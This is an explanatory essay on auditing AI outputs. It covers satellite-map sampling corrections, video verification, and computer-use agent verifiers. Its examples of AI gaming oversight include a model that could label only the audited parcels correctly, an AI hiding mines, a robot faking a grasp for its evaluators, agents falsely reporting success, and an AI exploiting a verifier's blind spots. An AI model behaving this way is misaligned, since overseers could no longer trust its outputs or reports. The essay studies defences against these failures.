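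## Checking maps made from satellite images

People who use satellite maps often need only a total, such as the area of forest cleared in a year. They can estimate it by checking a small random sample of places, even if a model has labelled far more than anyone could inspect. At 10 metres by 10 per pixel, a map of a country of 100,000 square kilometres has a billion pixels, and a person who spent five seconds on each would need about 158 years without a break. Breast screening is different because it has to reach a decision about every woman, so a person or a program must examine every mammogram.

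Single places are also hard to judge. At that resolution, a small house fills one pixel and a car only part of one. Few people are used to seeing the ground from above, and some things, such as cracked walls under an intact roof, aren't visible from there. But somebody can still visit a disputed field or observe it with another kind of sensor. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from Earth-observation data, says field visits are generally the best source of reference labels, though they are often unavailable for large areas. Most audits rely instead on interpreters, trained people who label sharper images by eye. The guide also warns that these images should date from the same period as the map, because the land may have changed in between.

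### Correcting the total

*Satellite Data Shows Resilience of Tigrayan Farmers in Crop Cultivation* (2023) estimated how much land farmers cultivated in northern Ethiopia during a civil war. It corrected the mapped areas using a reference sample stratified by the map's classes, meaning a separate random sample from each class. Simply counting the pixels in each class would usually give the wrong area, because every map contains errors, and false alarms and misses rarely cancel exactly.

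Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general version of this correction. For an average, such as the share of parcels that somebody has cleared, it is

estimate = mean of the model's labels over all places + mean of (true label − model's label) over the sample

where a label is 1 for "cleared" and 0 for "not cleared". The first term is the uncorrected total from the map, and the second measures how far the model's errors push that total up or down.

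Suppose a model marks 12% of a million equal parcels as cleared. Auditors pick 1,000 at random and find out what happened on each:

| | Really cleared | Not cleared | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model marked as cleared | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Model did not mark | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

False alarms make up 4% of the sample and misses 2%, so correcting the map's figure of 12% gives an estimated cleared area of 12% + 2% − 4% = 10%. The map classifies 94% of parcels correctly but overstates the cleared area by a fifth.

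The 95% interval around the estimate is

estimate ± 1.96 √(s²/n + v/N)

Here n is the number of checked parcels, N is the total number of parcels, s² is the variance of the differences between true and model labels, and v is the variance of the model's labels. With a million parcels, the second fraction is negligible. The differences have a variance of 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, which gives an interval from about 8.5% to 11.5%. Without the map, the auditors would know only that 100 of their 1,000 parcels were cleared, and their interval would be about 8.1% to 11.9%. They would have to check roughly 1,500 parcels to match the corrected map's precision. In a test on deforestation in the Amazon, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 21 labelled places with this method and 35 with the sample alone.

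For oversight, this method's main advantage is that it assumes nothing about how the model works. A model that labelled parcels at random, or deceptively, would widen the interval but would not bias the estimate. However, the model must not depend on the checked sample. If it had the list of parcels the auditors would visit, it could label those correctly and deliberately mislabel the rest. The model's owner should therefore precommit by handing over the finished map before anyone draws the sample.

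The same correction works for relationships as well as totals. Researchers increasingly use map labels to calculate, for instance, how forest loss changes with distance from a road. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) points out that results from the map alone may be biased, while results from ground measurements alone are unbiased but don't use the information in the map.

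### Using the labels efficiently

A poor map can be worse than none. Suppose the model still marks 12% of parcels, but with 7% false alarms and 5% misses. Its labels are right 88% of the time, yet the interval around the corrected estimate is now about 2.1 points either way, compared with 1.9 for the sample alone. The correction has to remove so much error that it adds more noise than the map takes away. (A map that marked nothing at all would be right about 90% of these parcels.)

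*PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the model's labels a weight w:

estimate = w × mean of the model's labels over all places + mean of (true label − w × model's label) over the sample

The weighted method chooses a weight, w, from the data. When w is 1, it is the same as the original method, and when w is 0, it ignores the map. In experiments where auditors had checked a large share of all the places, the original method did worse than the sample alone, and the weighted version did better than both. On the Amazon data, the two versions gave almost the same intervals because the predictions were very accurate.

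Auditors can also choose where to look. In the first example, two thirds of the marked parcels were really cleared, so a marked parcel is far more uncertain than an unmarked one, and it makes sense to check more of them. If the auditors check 300 marked and 700 unmarked parcels, they estimate the share cleared in each group and combine the two in proportion to the groups' sizes:

0.12 × 66.7% + 0.88 × 2.3% = 10%

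| How auditors use 1,000 checks | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Ignore the map | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| Original correction | 8.5% to 11.5% |
| Correction with the best weight (0.64) | 8.7% to 11.3% |
| Separate samples of 300 marked and 700 unmarked parcels | 8.8% to 11.2% |

A later method, from *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025), uses decision trees to make finer corrections. With 800 labelled places in the Amazon, its intervals were 9% narrower than those of *PPI++*. That is equivalent to having about 20% more labels, which is useful if each label requires a trip into the forest.

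### When the interpreters are wrong

All these intervals assume that the interpreters' labels are correct. The model's labels appear in the formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so over a large sample they cancel and leave the average of the interpreters' labels. The estimate therefore contains the interpreters' errors instead of the model's.

Suppose another 3% of parcels used to be natural forest and are now tree plantations, which look like forest from above to both the model and the interpreters. The true share of cleared parcels is then 13%, but the correction leaves out the plantations because the model and the interpreters agree on all of them. The estimate stays at 10%, and its interval of 8.5% to 11.5% excludes the true share. Checking 10,000 parcels would make matters worse by narrowing the interval to about 9.5% to 10.5%.

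Errors that interpreters make independently of the model can also bias the total. If 10% of parcels are cleared and interpreters mislabel 5% of each kind, they will report that 14% are cleared (9.5% + 4.5%). The mistakes don't cancel because there are nine times as many uncleared parcels to mislabel. Two such interpreters working independently would disagree about nearly one parcel in ten, which would show that some labels are wrong. As in arbitration, an error they shared would not show up as disagreement.

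Measured disagreement between interpreters varies widely. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* cites rates of 30% or more, with large differences between types of land. Two groups labelled the same images for *BD-SAT* (2024), a detailed land-cover map of the Dhaka area in Bangladesh. They confused roads with meadows of the same colour and texture, and some classes overlapped. After the groups studied their mistakes and reviewed the disputed areas, the highest rate of disagreement was 4.2%. The second group labelled as water 2.7% of the area that the first had labelled as marshland. Some of the improvement must come from better labels, but two groups can also reach agreement by adopting the same convention, which may be wrong.

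Fieldwork experience may not protect interpreters from such errors. *How response designs and class proportions affect the accuracy of validation data* (2019) reports no strong relationship between fieldwork experience and accuracy at reading images. But it cites evidence that people trained to inspect an image systematically do better than people who search at random.

Interpreters who see the map's label may simply confirm it, much as second readers of mammograms copy some of the first reader's recalls. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), an audit of American cropland, therefore hid the official crop map's label from its interpreters. At each sampled point, they judged the dominant land cover using a grid of nine smaller points on high-resolution images. They recorded their confidence, how many of the nine points agreed, which images they had used and how long they took.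 The grid makes the result less sensitive to small errors in position, but a label near the edge of a field then describes the neighbourhood rather than the exact point.

When two interpreters disagreed, the answer recorded with higher confidence was apparently used in most cases. In six cases they were equally confident, so they examined the point again together, using images from several years and, where available, street-level photographs. Confidence is a weak tie-breaker, because an interpreter can mistake pasture for cropland and still be quite sure. Street-level photographs are more useful because they show things that can't be seen from above.

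### Ships that do not broadcast

Reviewers can check a map against data from a second sensor instead of relying on another person's reading of the same image. Many ships broadcast their GPS positions, and radar satellites can detect ships whether or not they broadcast. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo and colleagues (2024) combined the two sources across the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. They found that public systems did not track 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels and missed 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessel activity.

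Including the ships missing from the broadcasts changes the map of where people fish. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Mapping Human Activity at Sea From Space*, the broadcasts suggest similar amounts of fishing in Asian and European waters, but in the satellite images seven of every ten fishing vessels were in Asia and only one was in Europe. An auditor who checked the broadcast map against more broadcasts would not have found this difference.

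A match between radar and a broadcast is good evidence that a ship was there, because the two sources fail for different reasons. A mismatch is harder to interpret. A radar detection with no broadcast may be a ship that isn't broadcasting, an oil platform, or a ship that moved between its last broadcast and the satellite's pass. At 10 knots, a ship covers about 1.5 kilometres in five minutes. A broadcast with no radar detection may come from a boat too small for the radar to detect, or it may give a false position.

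Researchers can compare two imperfect sources to estimate how much each one misses. Suppose 100 ships are broadcasting in an area, and radar detects 80 of them along with 240 ships that are not broadcasting. If the radar detects both kinds equally well, it has found 80% of the silent ships, so there are 300 of them, and 75% of all ships are silent. If silent ships are smaller and the radar finds only 60% of them, there are 400, and the share is 80%. Researchers can measure the detection rate for broadcasting ships directly, but they have to argue for the rate they use for silent ships. The same problem arises with interpreters, because errors that depend on the thing being measured don't show up in the comparison.

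Radar also can't directly show whether a ship is fishing. Global Fishing Watch used machine-learning models to decide which of the silent ships were probably fishing, so that label is less certain than the ship's position. Nor does silence prove that a ship is doing anything wrong. The European Space Agency's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked* notes that the law does not require every boat to broadcast.

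### Boxes and arrows at the Security Council

People who cannot read a satellite image can be misled when an object's location is certain but its label is not. On 5 February 2003, the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council satellite photographs of Iraqi sites as evidence of banned weapons. According to the transcript, The White House's *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), he warned that the photographs were hard for the average person to interpret, "hard for me", and then offered to explain what specialists took them to mean.

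One photograph showed an ammunition depot at Taji, with 15 bunkers outlined in yellow or red. Powell said that the four in red held chemical munitions. On a close-up, one arrow pointed to a building that supposedly contained special guards and equipment for detecting leaks, and another to a truck that Powell identified as a decontamination vehicle. A later photograph, taken just as UN inspectors were arriving, showed two of the bunkers without the vehicles. Powell took this as a sign that Iraq had cleaned up the site.

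The council members could see a building and a truck where the arrows pointed, but they could not tell from the picture whether the truck was for decontamination, or whether such trucks also visited ordinary depots. They also could not use the second photograph to test the explanation, because a truck at the bunkers counted as evidence of chemical weapons and its absence as evidence of concealment.

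The claim about chemical weapons was wrong. According to *Case Study: Iraq*, part of the official American commission of inquiry's 2005 report, investigators found after the invasion that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and they found no credible signs that it had resumed production. They looked into 11 sites where analysts had suspected shipments of chemical munitions, and inspected two in depth without finding any munitions. The photographs were genuine, so no test for forgery would have caught the mistake.

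Another site in the speech, Al Musayyib, shows how the error arose. Powell presented images of cargo vehicles and a supposed decontamination vehicle there in May 2002, and of bulldozed ground at the site two months later. After the war, the government's imagery agency re-examined its pictures of the site using inspections and interviews with former commanders. According to the commission, the agency concluded that the activity was conventional maintenance and logistics, and that grading the soil could be routine.

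The commission traces the wider judgment that Iraq had restarted production to a chain of inferences about a distinctive tanker truck, the "Samarra type", which Iraq had used in chemical shipments in the 1980s:

1. Satellite images showed these trucks at suspect sites.
2. The trucks therefore indicated chemical weapons.
3. There were so many of them that Iraq must have deployed the weapons with its forces.
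4. To do that, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

Only the first step was an observation. If each of the other three steps had been 80% likely given the one before, the conclusion would have been about 51% likely. The commission criticises analysts for not carrying the uncertainty of each step into the next. It says they should have considered that the trucks might be for water supply or firefighting, and that the cargo might be conventional weapons. The imagery agency had warned that "imagery alone can neither prove nor disprove a CW [chemical warfare] association".

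Analysts also believed that the trucks had become more active since March 2002, the month the United States began taking more pictures of suspect sites. If a truck visits a depot one day in ten, 20 pictures on different days will show it about twice and 50 pictures about five times, even though it visits no more often. Not all the analysts knew about the new schedule. They also had no earlier level of activity for comparison, because nobody had regularly photographed Al Musayyib before then. The commission thinks this probably contributed to the mistake, though it can't say how much.

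Before Powell's U.N. speech on Iraq, State Department analysts objected to 38 claims in a draft, and the drafters removed or changed 28, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*. One passage they kept was about a supposed decontamination vehicle at a suspected chemical site. The analysts had cautioned that Iraq might plausibly explain the activity as an exercise with conventional explosives, where a water truck would be common.

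An opponent with access to the same archive could have given the council something to check, as Bob did with the matching spots on the chest X-ray. A lay judge can compare a truck at Taji with similar trucks at depots that nobody suspected, or divide the number of sightings by the number of pictures. Either check would have shown how little the arrows established, though not that the bunkers were harmless. Both checks require material beyond the marked photographs, and Powell's side controlled that material.

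### Claims that sampling cannot settle

No experiment appears to have tested debate or a prover-verifier scheme on satellite images. These methods would be most useful for checking claims about particular places, because a random sample can easily miss rare errors. If auditors check 1,000 parcels out of a million and find no misses, the map could still contain about 3,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If an AI hid 100 illegal mines among the million parcels, there would be about a 90% chance that the sample included none of them. An opponent who found one mine could give the judge its coordinates, and the judge could send an inspector or order a sharper image.

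Auditors would have to keep the opponent's examples out of the random sample. In the earlier forest audit, suppose the opponent searched the whole map and found 50 more cleared parcels that the model had missed. If the auditors added these to their 1,000, the correction would change from −2 points to +2.9, and the estimate would rise from 10% to 14.9%, even though 50 parcels are only 0.005% of the million on the map. The auditors should correct those 50 labels on the map but calculate the total from the random sample alone.

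## Checking claims about video

An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 images. A random sample of them can give a reliable estimate of a total, such as how long a corridor was empty. But most disputes about video concern one event, which a sample can easily miss. If a model receives 64 evenly spaced frames from the hour, the frames are about 56 seconds apart, and the chance that any of them shows a two-second event is less than 4%.

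Many claims about video depend on the order of events. No single frame can show that a guard left before an alarm light came on. The judge needs a frame from each moment, with its timestamp, because the same two frames in the opposite order would make the claim false. Claims about causes are even harder to check, because a clip can show a push followed by a fall, but not whether the person would have fallen anyway.

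### Pointing to a moment

To point to an event in a video, a debater gives a start time, an end time and a box that follows the object from frame to frame. A trusted program can then cut the clip and draw the boxes. If an event lasts from second 14 to second 22 and a model cites seconds 12 to 20, the two spans share 6 of the 10 seconds they cover together, an overlap of 0.6. A common score for tracked boxes combines time and place:

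sum of the box overlaps in the shared frames / number of frames in either span

If the boxes overlap by 0.5 on average in the shared frames, the score is 0.3, but a person watching the clip might still find the citation usable.

A tracked box can be wrong even when it looks right in every frame. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and shuffles them. If the box following that cup jumps to a neighbouring one during a swap, it still surrounds a cup in every frame. An opponent can name the swap where the box jumped, and the judge has to watch only that second. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed this form of cross-examination for computations, where the opponent names a calculation step instead of a swap.

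Checking the claim "nobody entered the room", like checking "there is no nodule", requires either a full search or an opponent who can name a moment when someone came in. Fast playback makes a full search quicker if the event is a person walking through a door, but it could hide a hand slipping something into a pocket. Even a perfect search covers only what the camera recorded, and the room may have another door outside the camera's view.

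A model can cite a time in a video without having used the frames from that time. Shuffling the frames can reveal whether their order matters to its answer. When Rahman and colleagues changed the order of the frames in short clips, the accuracy of one model, Video-LLaVA, fell by 15.4 points, compared with 3.8 points when they changed something irrelevant to the question.

### The robot that seemed to grasp

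One of the best-known failures of human oversight involved short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method developed with DeepMind for training an AI without writing down its goal. A person repeatedly watches two clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The program fits a reward function to these choices, trains the AI to score well on it, and shows the person new pairs of clips whose ranking is most uncertain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated experience.

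A robot was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp in the video clips. The evaluators approved the clips, so training reinforced this behavior.

The robot did not need to intend to deceive the evaluators. They could reward only what the camera showed, so two states that looked the same on camera earned the same reward, and training could settle on whichever was easier to reach. Hovering in front of the object was presumably easier than picking it up. More evaluators watching the same clips would not have helped much, because the clips lacked the information needed to tell the two apart.

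OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which fixed this problem. Such lines are easy to add, but someone has to notice the trick first. A second camera at the side would rule out any pose that looks right only from the front, but it would give evaluators twice as much video to watch, and a capable robot might find a pose that looks right from both angles. Pressure sensors in the fingers would measure contact directly, but they need installing and calibrating, and a robot could trigger them by squeezing the table. A better test might be to have the robot carry the object to another place, because a fake grasp would leave the object behind. This takes longer and works only for tasks where failure would be as easy to see.

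### Screen recordings of software agents

AI agents that operate computers create a similar problem. A screen recording may show an agent filling in a form and reporting success even though the form was never saved. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) proves that when the deciding fact is off-screen, a check of a single screenshot cannot approve any runs without also approving some failed ones. If the screen looks the same whether or not the form was saved, the check must give the same verdict in both cases. A full recording helps if it shows the agent pressing "Save", but the server may still have rejected the form.

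In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often verifiers approve failed agent runs. Their baseline was a vision-language model that judged each run in one pass from the observations it was given. Their own system first lists what the task requires, then inspects the screen, files and databases that the agent left behind. It treats the agent's report of success as a claim to check, and it may abstain. Both used the same underlying model, and each benchmark's official checker supplied the correct verdicts.

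| Tasks | Failed runs approved by the one-pass judge | Failed runs approved by VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 30% |

VeriCUA's stricter rules for evidence and its option to abstain probably explain more of the fall in false approvals than the files and databases do. On the phone tasks, adding files and databases to its screen checks left false approvals unchanged, though it let VeriCUA decide more cases and recognise more of the successful runs.

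When VeriCUA had only the recording to work from, it still did better than three other judges, but by a smaller margin. On a set of difficult recordings with human labels, it was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the best of the other judges. On one collection of web tasks, 23% of the recordings did not settle whether the agent had succeeded, and in those cases the system fell back on its initial judgment.

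People also approve failed runs. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs from an existing benchmark that had apparently been counted as successes and rejected eight. In one, the agent had to find a product whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one that showed a phone screenshot. The paper calls this 8 in 30 a false-positive rate, but it is the share of approvals that were wrong. The table above gives the share of failures that were approved, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

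Checking every step of a recording causes a different problem. If a verifier wrongly objects to a share ε of harmless steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false objection in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If each check has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong check over 25 steps is 72%. Abrich therefore checks only the steps that change something permanently, such as submitting a form. With three such steps, the chance falls to 14%.

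Abrich's system combines these checks with others that reopen the saved record. On 52 runs of hospital paperwork, undetected failures fell from 32 to one. But the system stopped 45 runs and referred them to a person, and 17 of those had nothing wrong. The share of tasks it completed and verified without help fell from 38.5% to 11.5%.

### What a video verifier's score measures

Developers usually have no database for checking claims about a recording of the physical world, so they have to rely on verifier models that compare the claims with the video. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) found that a verifier's score depends heavily on which false claims the test includes.

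Weng and Huang began with computer-drawn puzzles, including the three cups. A verifier succeeded if it preferred the true sequence of hiding places to a false one. Some false sequences started under the wrong cup, so the opening frame was enough to refute them. Others started and ended correctly but went wrong in between. In six combinations of model and puzzle, verifiers preferred the true sequence 85% to 96% of the time when the false one had a wrong start, but only 46% to 58% when the error was in the middle. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. Weng and Huang selected these six partly because accuracy dropped in this way, but no model was clearly better than chance at catching errors in the middle on either of the two main puzzles.

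To see whether the models lacked the ability or just needed to reason in writing, Weng and Huang made pairs of videos with identical first and last frames. The verifier chose between the same two sequences for both videos, but the correct choice differed. A model that always gives the same answer gets no pairs right, and one that guesses at random gets 25% of them right.

| Model | Pairs right, answering at once | Pairs right, after written reasoning |
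|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.2% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9.2% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| Molmo2-8B | 1.7% | 25.0% |

When the models answered immediately, they failed because they could not work out where the swaps left the ball. Replacing the frames with a written list of the swaps barely helped, but all four models got every pair right when they received a list of the ball's positions after each swap. This suggests that in debates about video, the debater should write out the state after every event. A weak judge can then compare claims without doing the tracking, and an opponent can attack the first wrong entry.

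The events in the puzzles were easy to find because each frame showed a swap with a printed label. Weng and Huang also used 400 ordinary videos, where the verifier had to find the event on its own. For one video, the true statement was that some jars were partly hidden when a cell phone first appeared. One false statement changed a detail (the jars were fully visible), and the other left out the event (the phone never appeared). Two annotators who watched the full videos agreed on 98.2% of the labels.

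Here, written reasoning did not significantly improve any model's accuracy, and it made two of them much worse at rejecting denials. Qwen's accuracy on denials fell from 66.6% to 43.1%, and InternVL's from 86.5% to 63.6%. In a related analysis of 440 wrong answers from Qwen, the model concluded in 396 that the event never happened. It had apparently failed to find the event in its frames and taken that as evidence for the denial. An opponent could correct this mistake by citing the second when the event occurs, though Weng and Huang did not test that.

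InternVL's high score for rejecting denials is also misleading. It rejected 74.6% of them without any video, so it may have been biased towards rejecting statements that something never happens. Qwen rejected only 8.3% without the video. Shuffling the frames changed the accuracy of models that answered immediately by at most 5.6 points, even though many of the questions were about time.

These differences matter when a developer has to choose a verifier. Weng and Huang compared eight options, the four models with and without written reasoning. They picked the best option on 320 videos and tested it on the other 80, repeating this with many splits. When they chose by accuracy against denials, they always picked InternVL without reasoning, which was right 54.1% of the time when the false statement changed a detail. Choosing by accuracy on changed details instead raised this to 63.0%, a gain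 of 8.9 points (95% interval 2.5 to 15.3).

They then had another model write five answers to each question and let a verifier pick one:

| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First answer, no verifier | 44.0% |
| InternVL, the choice based on denials | 47.8% to 48.5% |
| Qwen, the choice based on changed details | 53.3% to 53.5% |
| A perfect verifier | 72.3% to 72.5% |

The ranges allow for a few answers whose correctness was unclear. Qwen did better here because the answering model rarely denied events. Of 100 wrong answers that Weng and Huang examined, 73 got a detail wrong and 3 denied the event. They recommend testing a verifier on the kinds of errors it will face. This is sound advice for ordinary mistakes, but an AI trained to win approval could learn which errors its verifier misses and make more of those. Developers would have to keep testing the verifier on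 the AI's latest answers.

### Slow motion and camera angle

People judging a video can see every frame and still reach different conclusions depending on how it is presented. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) describes experiments by Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse. Participants watched a robbery that ended in a shooting, either at normal speed or in slow motion. Those who saw it in slow motion were more likely to think the gunman had acted intentionally. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the time he had to assess the situation at 69, compared with 55 at normal speed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*.

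The researchers used the responses to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people. At normal speed, 39 juries were unanimously ready to convict before discussing the case, and in slow motion 150 were. The effect on individual viewers was smaller than this fourfold difference, because a jury counted only if all 12 members agreed. If the simulation drew jurors independently, about 76% of individuals were ready to convict at normal speed and about 85% in slow motion, since 0.76¹² is about 0.04 and 0.85¹² is about 0.14.

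Telling viewers how much time had really passed reduced the effect but did not remove it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can slow-motion video bias jury trials?* reports that in the case behind the experiment, the gunman fired the fatal shot two seconds after a police officer appeared at the door. Playback speed could matter because the jury had to decide whether he had panicked or planned to kill.

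Training may protect some judges from being misled by slow motion. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found no significant difference between how elite officials rated intent in slow motion and at normal speed. It suggests that slow motion may even help them tell moderate fouls from severe ones. These officials judge fouls for a living, so the result may not apply to lay judges.

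The position of the camera also affects how viewers judge a video. In *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent*, Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) ran eight experiments in which viewers saw less intent in body camera footage than in dashboard camera footage, partly because the person wearing the camera is less visible. The dashboard view isn't necessarily more accurate.

A debater who controls the speed, the camera and the length of the clip can influence the verdict without altering a frame. Alice would choose slow motion to argue that an act was deliberate, and Bob would choose normal speed to argue that it wasn't. The judge may need slow motion to see which of two cars moved first, so banning it would go too far. But the program could play every clip at normal speed first, with a clock on the screen, and the judge could use slow motion only to decide what happened, not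 whether it was deliberate. Bob should also be able to lengthen Alice's clip, just as he can widen a crop, and to show the same seconds from any other camera.

The debaters' words can also affect what the judge sees in a video. Scientific American's *Video evidence and eyewitness accounts* reports 2024 research in which a lawyer's description of a video influenced how jurors perceived it. Showing the clip before either debater describes it might reduce this effect.

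### One chase, different viewers

Judges may disagree about a video even when it is presented fairly. In 2007, the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a police officer had ended a high-speed chase by ramming the fleeing car, leaving its driver, Victor Harris, paralysed. Eight of the nine justices thought video from the police cars showed Harris endangering lives, and the majority said it was "happy to allow the videotape to speak for itself". The ninth justice thought the same video supported Harris.

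Kahan and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, gave about 1,350 Americans a list of facts that both sides accepted, then showed them roughly six minutes of the chase. About three quarters agreed that the danger justified ending the chase in a way that put Harris's life at risk. The table shows how some groups rated two of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

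| Viewers | Harris put the public at great risk of death | The danger justified the officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5.03 | 4.55 |
| Black | 4.42 | 3.51 |
| Republicans | 5.14 | 4.82 |
| Democrats | 4.85 | 4.07 |
| More hierarchical values | 5.05 | 4.73 |
| More egalitarian values | 4.90 | 4.14 |

Only about 80 of the participants were Black, so the averages for that group are less certain. Together, the recorded characteristics explained between 4% and 14% of the variation in people's answers, so most of the variation was among people with similar characteristics. But the effects of several characteristics can add up. Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues estimated that 87% of viewers like a wealthy, conservative white man from Arizona would find the officer's decision justified, compared with 36% of viewers like a liberal Black woman from Pennsylvania with a modest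 income.

Each pair of groups in the table differed more on whether the decision was justified than on whether Harris was dangerous. A debate should therefore break "the driver was reckless" into claims such as "he crossed the centre line while a car was approaching", for which a debater can cite a time and a box. Judges may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which no clip can settle. The participants heard no opposing arguments and did not discuss the video with each other, so the experiment can't show whether a debate would bring their views closer.

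Some of the smaller claims depended on which copy of the video people watched. The Supreme Court had posted a black-and-white version on its website, in which viewers could not see the colour of the traffic lights or clearly make out brake lights. In the colour version that Kahan and colleagues used, some indistinct flashes turned out to be street signs and the headlights of cars that had pulled over. The majority had written that Harris ran several red lights, but readers who followed the Court's link could not have checked this.
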